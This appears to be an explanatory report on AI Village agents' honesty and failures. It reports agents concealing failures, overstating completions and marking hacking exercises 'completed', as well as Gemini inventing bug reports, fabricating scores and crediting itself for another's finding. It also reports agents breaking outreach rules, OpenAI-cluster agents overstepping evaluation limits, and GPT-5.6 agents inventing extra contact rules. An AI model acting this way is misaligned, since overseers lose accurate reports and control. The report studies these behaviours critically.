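Tekofsky names Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village as of November 2025. All seven of its outreach emails were accurate, while GPT-5, which also sent seven, repeated the false Heifer story. The controlled study gives this ranking some support, since Gemini 2.5 Pro concealed fewer failures than Claude 4 Sonnet in all five kinds of task. But Claude 4 Sonnet was never in the Village, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still concealed at least half of its failures in three of the five kinds of task.

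Seven emails is also a small sample. Most of the Claude agents were still accurate at about that point in the puzzle campaign, and Gemini may have stopped before it became less accurate. It sent so few partly because it spent much of the poverty campaign trying to get back into its email account. Gemini also regularly misreported its own misclicks as bugs.

GPT-5's zero in the last row of the table should be read with caution because GPT-5 was also the judge. GPT-5 still often wrote a substitute file, but it labelled the file as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to OpenAI's training against deception. That training didn't carry over to the very similar task in the row above, where GPT-5 concealed the problem more often than either of the other two models.

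For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the most detailed account comes from outside the Village. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, describes one safety researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts, then presented a long list of achievements that implied they had finished. Other copies of the model reviewing the work sometimes believed the list. The researcher had seen no clear, obviously intentional lie from them. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't, so they evidently had the information but hadn't volunteered it. Opus 4.6 did this less than Opus 4.5. His tasks were unusually hard, so ordinary users probably see less of it.

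According to a comment under the Redwood Research essay, Village agents given a set of hacking exercises simply changed the status of the tasks to "completed".

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which joined the Village in March 2026, has a similar record. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes an agent that "overstates completions". In one research project, it was supposed to evaluate 160 items with a language model but had no access to one, so it wrote a script that produced scores from Gemini's own expectations. When GPT-5.5 noticed, Gemini admitted it immediately. In another goal, which involved games, Gemini found that it could automate a simple arithmetic game and claimed thousands of completed games. During the same goal, according to AI Digest's timeline, DeepSeek-V3.2 announced that some educational games it had written offered a 320-fold advantage in value,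 but no other agent adopted them.

Newer agents seem to put more emphasis on proof. Kozobarich describes how the agents in the 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders relied on official donation links and public receipts in case people didn't trust a campaign run by AIs. They put more effort into this than into finding donors. These measures didn't stop the agents from falsely announcing a fundraising record, because the receipts covered only the money they had raised themselves.

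Tekofsky wrote in February 2026 that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones. That may well be right, but nobody has published a count of false reports per model.

### What staff did about it

Staff first intervened before the emails, over an experiment the agents planned in September 2025 on how far people trust recommendations from AI. Opus 4.1 wanted 90 experimental conditions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet imagined rooms and time slots for in-person sessions. The plan would have offered participants money, confidentiality and ethics board approval, none of which the agents could provide. According to AI Village's *Research Robots*, staff asked the agents to reconsider the design before they recruited anyone. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey with false promises of payment and ethical review, but never shared it.

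After discovering the autumn emails, staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited ones. Over the holidays, agents pursuing a goal to perform acts of kindness sent another wave, this time of thank-you notes. The programmer Simon Willison found one in the Village's records that GPT-5.2 had sent to The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches research skills. It praised the group's lessons and asked for no reply. Nothing in it was obviously false, but some recipients of such notes regarded them as spam.

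By June 2026, an agent that wanted to contact a stranger had to submit the recipient and the text to staff for approval. Binksmith explains that staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient, because agents tended to overestimate that value or ignore it. The stated test doesn't include accuracy, and although a reviewer may catch a false claim, an invented endorsement from a real charity is hard to recognize without checking. Replies to people who wrote first don't need approval.

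The system also depends on the agents' cooperation. When staff refuse a request, the scaffold tells the agent not to send the message but doesn't block it from doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* explained the rule to readers, but during the same fundraiser the agent pitched the campaign to journalists until a staff member reminded it that unsolicited outreach was forbidden.

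## Why did the agents get stuck, and what came of their calls for help?

Agents in the Village got stuck for three main reasons: they misclicked or misread their screens, websites blocked them for being bots, or they put their effort into something that didn't matter. When they explained why they were stuck, they often gave the wrong reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the most accurate emails of the autumn campaigns, kept reporting faults in its computer, most of which didn't exist.

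### Misclicks, blocked sites and busywork

An agent has trouble recognising its own misclicks, because a broken button would produce the same unchanged screenshot. A click can also land on something else. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated a chat icon on its toolbar, clicked where it thought the icon was, and opened the calculator. It reported a "chat-to-calculator bug". (Ophira Horwitz, like Kozobarich, is a regular viewer with no formal tie to the project.)

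Misreading a page can do more damage than a misclick because nothing looks wrong. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents discovered after the merchandise contest that their T-shirts came in only one size. The agents hadn't understood the interface of Printful, the service that printed the shirts. In August 2025, they spent two days trying to share a Google Form that only o3 could open, until a human found the right link.

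Some obstacles were deliberate restrictions by websites. In the merchandise contest, o3 ran into CAPTCHAs when it tried to open a shop on Redbubble. Staff had given the agents a staff member's details to use when a site required human verification. Reddit banned o1 during the 2025 fundraiser and blocked the agents' poverty campaign that October, and CAPTCHAs delayed recruitment for their experiment on human subjects. These failures are weak evidence about the agents' abilities, since the sites were working as their owners intended. Better models don't necessarily get further. In June 2026 staff acknowledged that GitHub, the code-sharing site, had banned some agents' accounts. Agents can now fill in a form asking a human volunteer to complete a verification step for them.

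o3 and GPT-5 lost a lot of time to work that nobody had asked for. Tekofsky writes that both neglected their assigned goals for weeks on end in favour of spreadsheets. In the week when agents competed to finish games, o3 scrolled through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet, and the timeline has it doing this all week. It could have started a game at any point.

On the last day of the poverty project, the agents tried to correct a two-space indentation error in a configuration file. Login failures and interface problems kept them from uploading the correction to GitHub, but they also chose to spend the whole day on it. In late November, when the goal was to write newsletters, several agents were still debugging code left over from the poverty project, apparently because o3 had drawn them into it.

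### Gemini's message in a bottle

Gemini 2.5 Pro's best-known breakdown came during the merchandise contest of summer 2025. Earlier, during a break in June, it accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support, and Twitter suspended its account, according to the timeline.

Soon after the contest began, two Claude agents had shops open while Gemini was still trying to sign up to Printful. Gemini blamed a bug in the browser's password manager. In an account it later wrote for AI Village, Gemini said that a "Publish" button then didn't respond, a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue, and it couldn't reach the folder with its designs. It said its terminal (the window for typed commands), browser and email then all broke.

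Staff checked the account and added corrections. Most of the "bugs" were Gemini's own mistakes, because it tended to misclick or fill in fields wrongly and then blame the system. The password manager had worked properly, but the scaffold's terminal did have a problem at one point. The notes that led Gemini to expect more bugs therefore recorded one real fault among many of its own mistakes.

Gemini emailed the Village's helpdesk for help but ignored the staff's reply. On 9 July, the Village's 99th day, it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site for posting web pages. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes the message, which described Gemini's computer as in "a state of advanced, cascading failure". Gemini also wrote that it was "completely isolated", although staff had answered its email and it had just used the same computer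 to publish the message.

The chat was closed to humans by then, so the next day a staff member called Zak set up a way for himself and Larissa Schiavo, who had dealt with Gemini before, to join. Gemini kept checking its email, and they had to remind it that they were waiting in the chat to help. Zak worked out that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing a tool for finding a button's screen coordinates. After a full restart, Gemini could work again.

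When Gemini said it had only a day left, the contest had six more days to run. Gemini's shop had been open since about 3 July, almost a week before the plea. It uploaded its T-shirt around 11 July, just after the intervention, which suggests that the help worked, at least for this task. The shop's four sales brought in $22 of profit.

### Reading the distress

During the rescue, Schiavo asked Gemini how it was feeling. It said it was relieved but also "anxious about the time I've lost". Schiavo, whose account Carrigan quotes, warns against taking such reports at face value, though she thinks they are better than no evidence. A person who asks for help usually feels bad about being stuck, but Gemini may have asked only because it learned in training that the words "help me" often lead somebody to step in and improve the result. People did step in, which is consistent with that explanation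 but also with others.

Gemini also produces this sort of language outside the Village. In August 2025, PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* described a session in which Gemini failed to fix a coding bug and repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI products at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". *Import AI 450* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Google's competitor Anthropic, covers research that found that Gemini and Gemma, Google's family of open models, "reliably produce distress-like" responses.

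So the Village's notes can't be the whole explanation, though they probably made things worse. *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026) describes research that found a model's stated beliefs can drift as its context accumulates, even when nobody is trying to change them. Gemini seems to have tended to dramatise failure from the start, and its memory file then added more failures to its context.

### Bug reports that other agents believed

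Other agents adopted Gemini's explanation for its troubles. During a week of debates in September 2025, the agents stopped debating and documented bugs instead, although staff repeatedly told them to return to the goal. According to the timeline, the agents couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs. The other 52% weren't necessarily real, because an agent can reproduce a "bug" by repeating its own misclick.

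Later that month staff had the agents give one another "therapy" for their recurring problems. Gemini kept announcing that it was waiting. After another agent pointed this out, it stayed quiet for more than 100 minutes one day and 175 the next, though it occasionally relapsed and announced that it was waiting silently. Carrigan saw a real change in its behaviour. But the exercise mostly changed how Gemini responded to being stuck, and the agent kept misclicking.

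Gemini once led the other agents through a week of debugging, and they recorded 26 bugs. In December the Village's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this, recorded the correction in memory as "The Great Misinterpretation", and wrote that the failures it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

On the last day of the chess tournament, Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs" to the helpdesk, and staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds. Gemini called their behaviour "deeply disappointing" and quit.

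Gemini's bug reports sounded technical and certain, and the Claude agents, who usually trusted staff the most, gradually accepted them. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw these agents stop attempting tasks they could have done because they believed the environment was broken. At one point the group was convinced that staff hadn't spoken to it for two months. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their article as far from rigorous and don't count the abandoned tasks, but Tekofsky independently reports the same effect, so it is fairly well supported.

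It is harder to tell whether Gemini knew it was misclicking. In its published chain of thought, it sometimes treated a problem as a simple misclick while still reporting a bug in its chat messages and memory file. It may have known the problem was a misclick and reported a bug anyway. But Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that viewers were reading summaries by a smaller model, in which case the misclick explanation could have come from that model instead of Gemini.

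### The manifesto and the nine-minute recovery

By June 2026 Gemini had moved from reporting bugs to claiming that an intelligent adversary was working through its system. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that offered "irrefutable proof" of this adversary. The other agents were playing text adventure games that month. Gemini spent a week documenting 58 "attacks", according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a timeline page written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there.

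On 22 June, staff made helping Gemini the goal for the whole Village, and fifteen agents turned up. Staff let the other agents control Gemini's computer remotely and told them to stick to what they thought was "logical and real".

At first Gemini treated everything as support for its theory. When a web search for a tool to change its firewall returned results, it concluded that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that a specific enough search could get past the filter. The other agents urged it to leave the firewall alone. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had found were normal firewall behaviour. Others suggested simple tests, such as requesting a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked, and Gemini said it was retracting its "hostile adversary" framework.

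AI Village's *Saving Gemini* puts the recovery at nine minutes. AI Digest's page gives about three hours, but this includes installing Hyphanet, where Gemini published its retraction. Several agents slowed the installation by typing into the same window at once, which turned one command into "2kdir". Claude Opus 4.7 eventually told all but one agent to stop typing.

The tests may explain why Gemini changed its mind so quickly. Staff had been telling it for a year that its computer was fine, but it had only their word to weigh against its memory file. This time Gemini ran the checks itself and got results that were hard to reconcile with its theory. The 15 agents also all told it the same thing, and in this group that could have persuaded it even if they had been wrong.

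A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory. Gemini had gone back to working on the Village's goals but was no better at them, and AI Village wrote that "everything is now a bug". The nine-minute conversation had changed how Gemini explained its misclicks but had not made its clicking more accurate.

The new explanation may not have lasted. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote and updated in November 2026, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long". During a project that month, Gemini called a website's search and filters "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed. The profile adds that Gemini's difficulties with browsers and typing were real, but it blamed the tool before checking.

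Gemini had done much better in between, when its goal was to write fiction. It pasted chapters into the chat and Claude Opus 4.8 formatted and published them, so Gemini barely needed a graphical interface. By mid-October it had produced more than 3,000 chapters. It wasn't stuck, though it still relied heavily on Opus, which also had to fix its titles and catch its continuity errors.

### What newer models changed

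According to Tekofsky, Gemini 3 Pro, which joined in late 2025, kept going through setbacks without expressing distress. But Kozobarich and Horwitz describe it treating its inbox as a "war of attrition" and the Village as an opponent that adapted to stop it. It also suspected that it was in a test or a simulation. When the director told the agents that Gemini models were especially prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs.

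This was a sensible request, and a better response than posting a plea on Telegraph. The volunteer couldn't reproduce the bugs. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in memory that it had disproved them itself through careful testing, and didn't mention the director. The conclusion it saved was still correct, and would be useful in later sessions.

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly avoided these problems. Tekofsky attributes its faster pace to more reliable and effective actions. It led Claude 3.7 Sonnet in chess matches, and for another goal it made 18 exhibits for a digital museum while Sonnet made eight. Even so, she found that late 2025 agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

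Busywork also continued in new forms. Tekofsky wrote in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 hadn't shown o3's habit of abandoning goals for spreadsheets. But when the agents were supposed to elect a leader in January 2026, all the GPT agents instead ran an infrastructure team for the election, according to AI Village. That spring, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor it, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new tasks. Over the summer, the GPT-5.6 agents began setting themselves stricter limits on contacting others than their prompts required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was to reach out to other AI agents.

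### Why the 2026 fundraiser raised less

The spring 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders was the closest repeat of an earlier goal. AI Digest ran the latest models for a similar number of hours as in the 2025 fundraiser, and they raised $510, about a quarter of the previous year's total. Yet the newer models were clearly more capable. They built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, whereas some of the 2025 agents had kept falling asleep or repeating themselves.

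Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less interested. Most of the 2025 donations came from people watching the Village, who at the time could also talk to the agents and help them. By 2026 the chat was closed to viewers, and a fundraiser run by AIs was less of a novelty because many people used AI agents at work.

The agents also looked for donors in the wrong place, promoting the fundraiser mostly to other AIs after spending a week talking to agents outside the Village. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, an agent blogging site with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. On Twitter, where the agents could reach humans, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds the year before.

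Tekofsky treats the loss of human interest as the larger cause, and she is probably right, since the 2025 agents weren't especially good at finding donors either. But that loss is hard to separate from the agents' own choices. Staff had forbidden unsolicited outreach after the earlier spam, which made humans harder to reach and may have made sites full of other agents more attractive. The agents could still have posted more in public places that people read. The two fundraisers differed in too many ways to tell how much each cause contributed.

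### Impossible tasks without a score

A stuck agent could overstep its limits, which is worse than wasting time. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents in an OpenAI research cluster went beyond the limits of their evaluation. Most or all of those agents had impossible tasks. In its response to the report, AI Village says its own agents had never turned to desperate strategies, although staff had asked them to reduce global poverty and suffering. It suggests that this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for succeeding, and they probably know it.

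The idea is plausible, but the two settings differed in many other ways. OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of two models, sometimes without cybersecurity safeguards and with no instructions for contacting the researchers. The Village ran 27 agents, always with safeguards and a helpdesk address in their prompts. Its goals were also impossible in a less strict sense. An agent that can't end poverty can still build a website and call that progress, but it has no similar substitute when a test has no solution.

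Two incidents, neither an act of desperation, suggest that Village agents also care about scores that have no consequences for them. GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle, and in the summer of 2026, when staff gave the agents something to maximise, many of them spent time reasoning about how to adjust the scoring.

AI Village's own supporting evidence is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which struggled however easy the task was, as if being a long-running agent were itself an impossible task. According to AI Village, a deeper analysis concluded that despair did push Gemini into misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Most visibly, it abandoned the Village's goals to fight an adversary that didn't exist. If the analysis is right, it supports a link between despair and misalignment. But nobody was scoring Gemini either, so its case counts against the idea that agents without a score are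 safe from despair. A better test would give copies of one model the same unsolvable task and tell only some of them that their score mattered.
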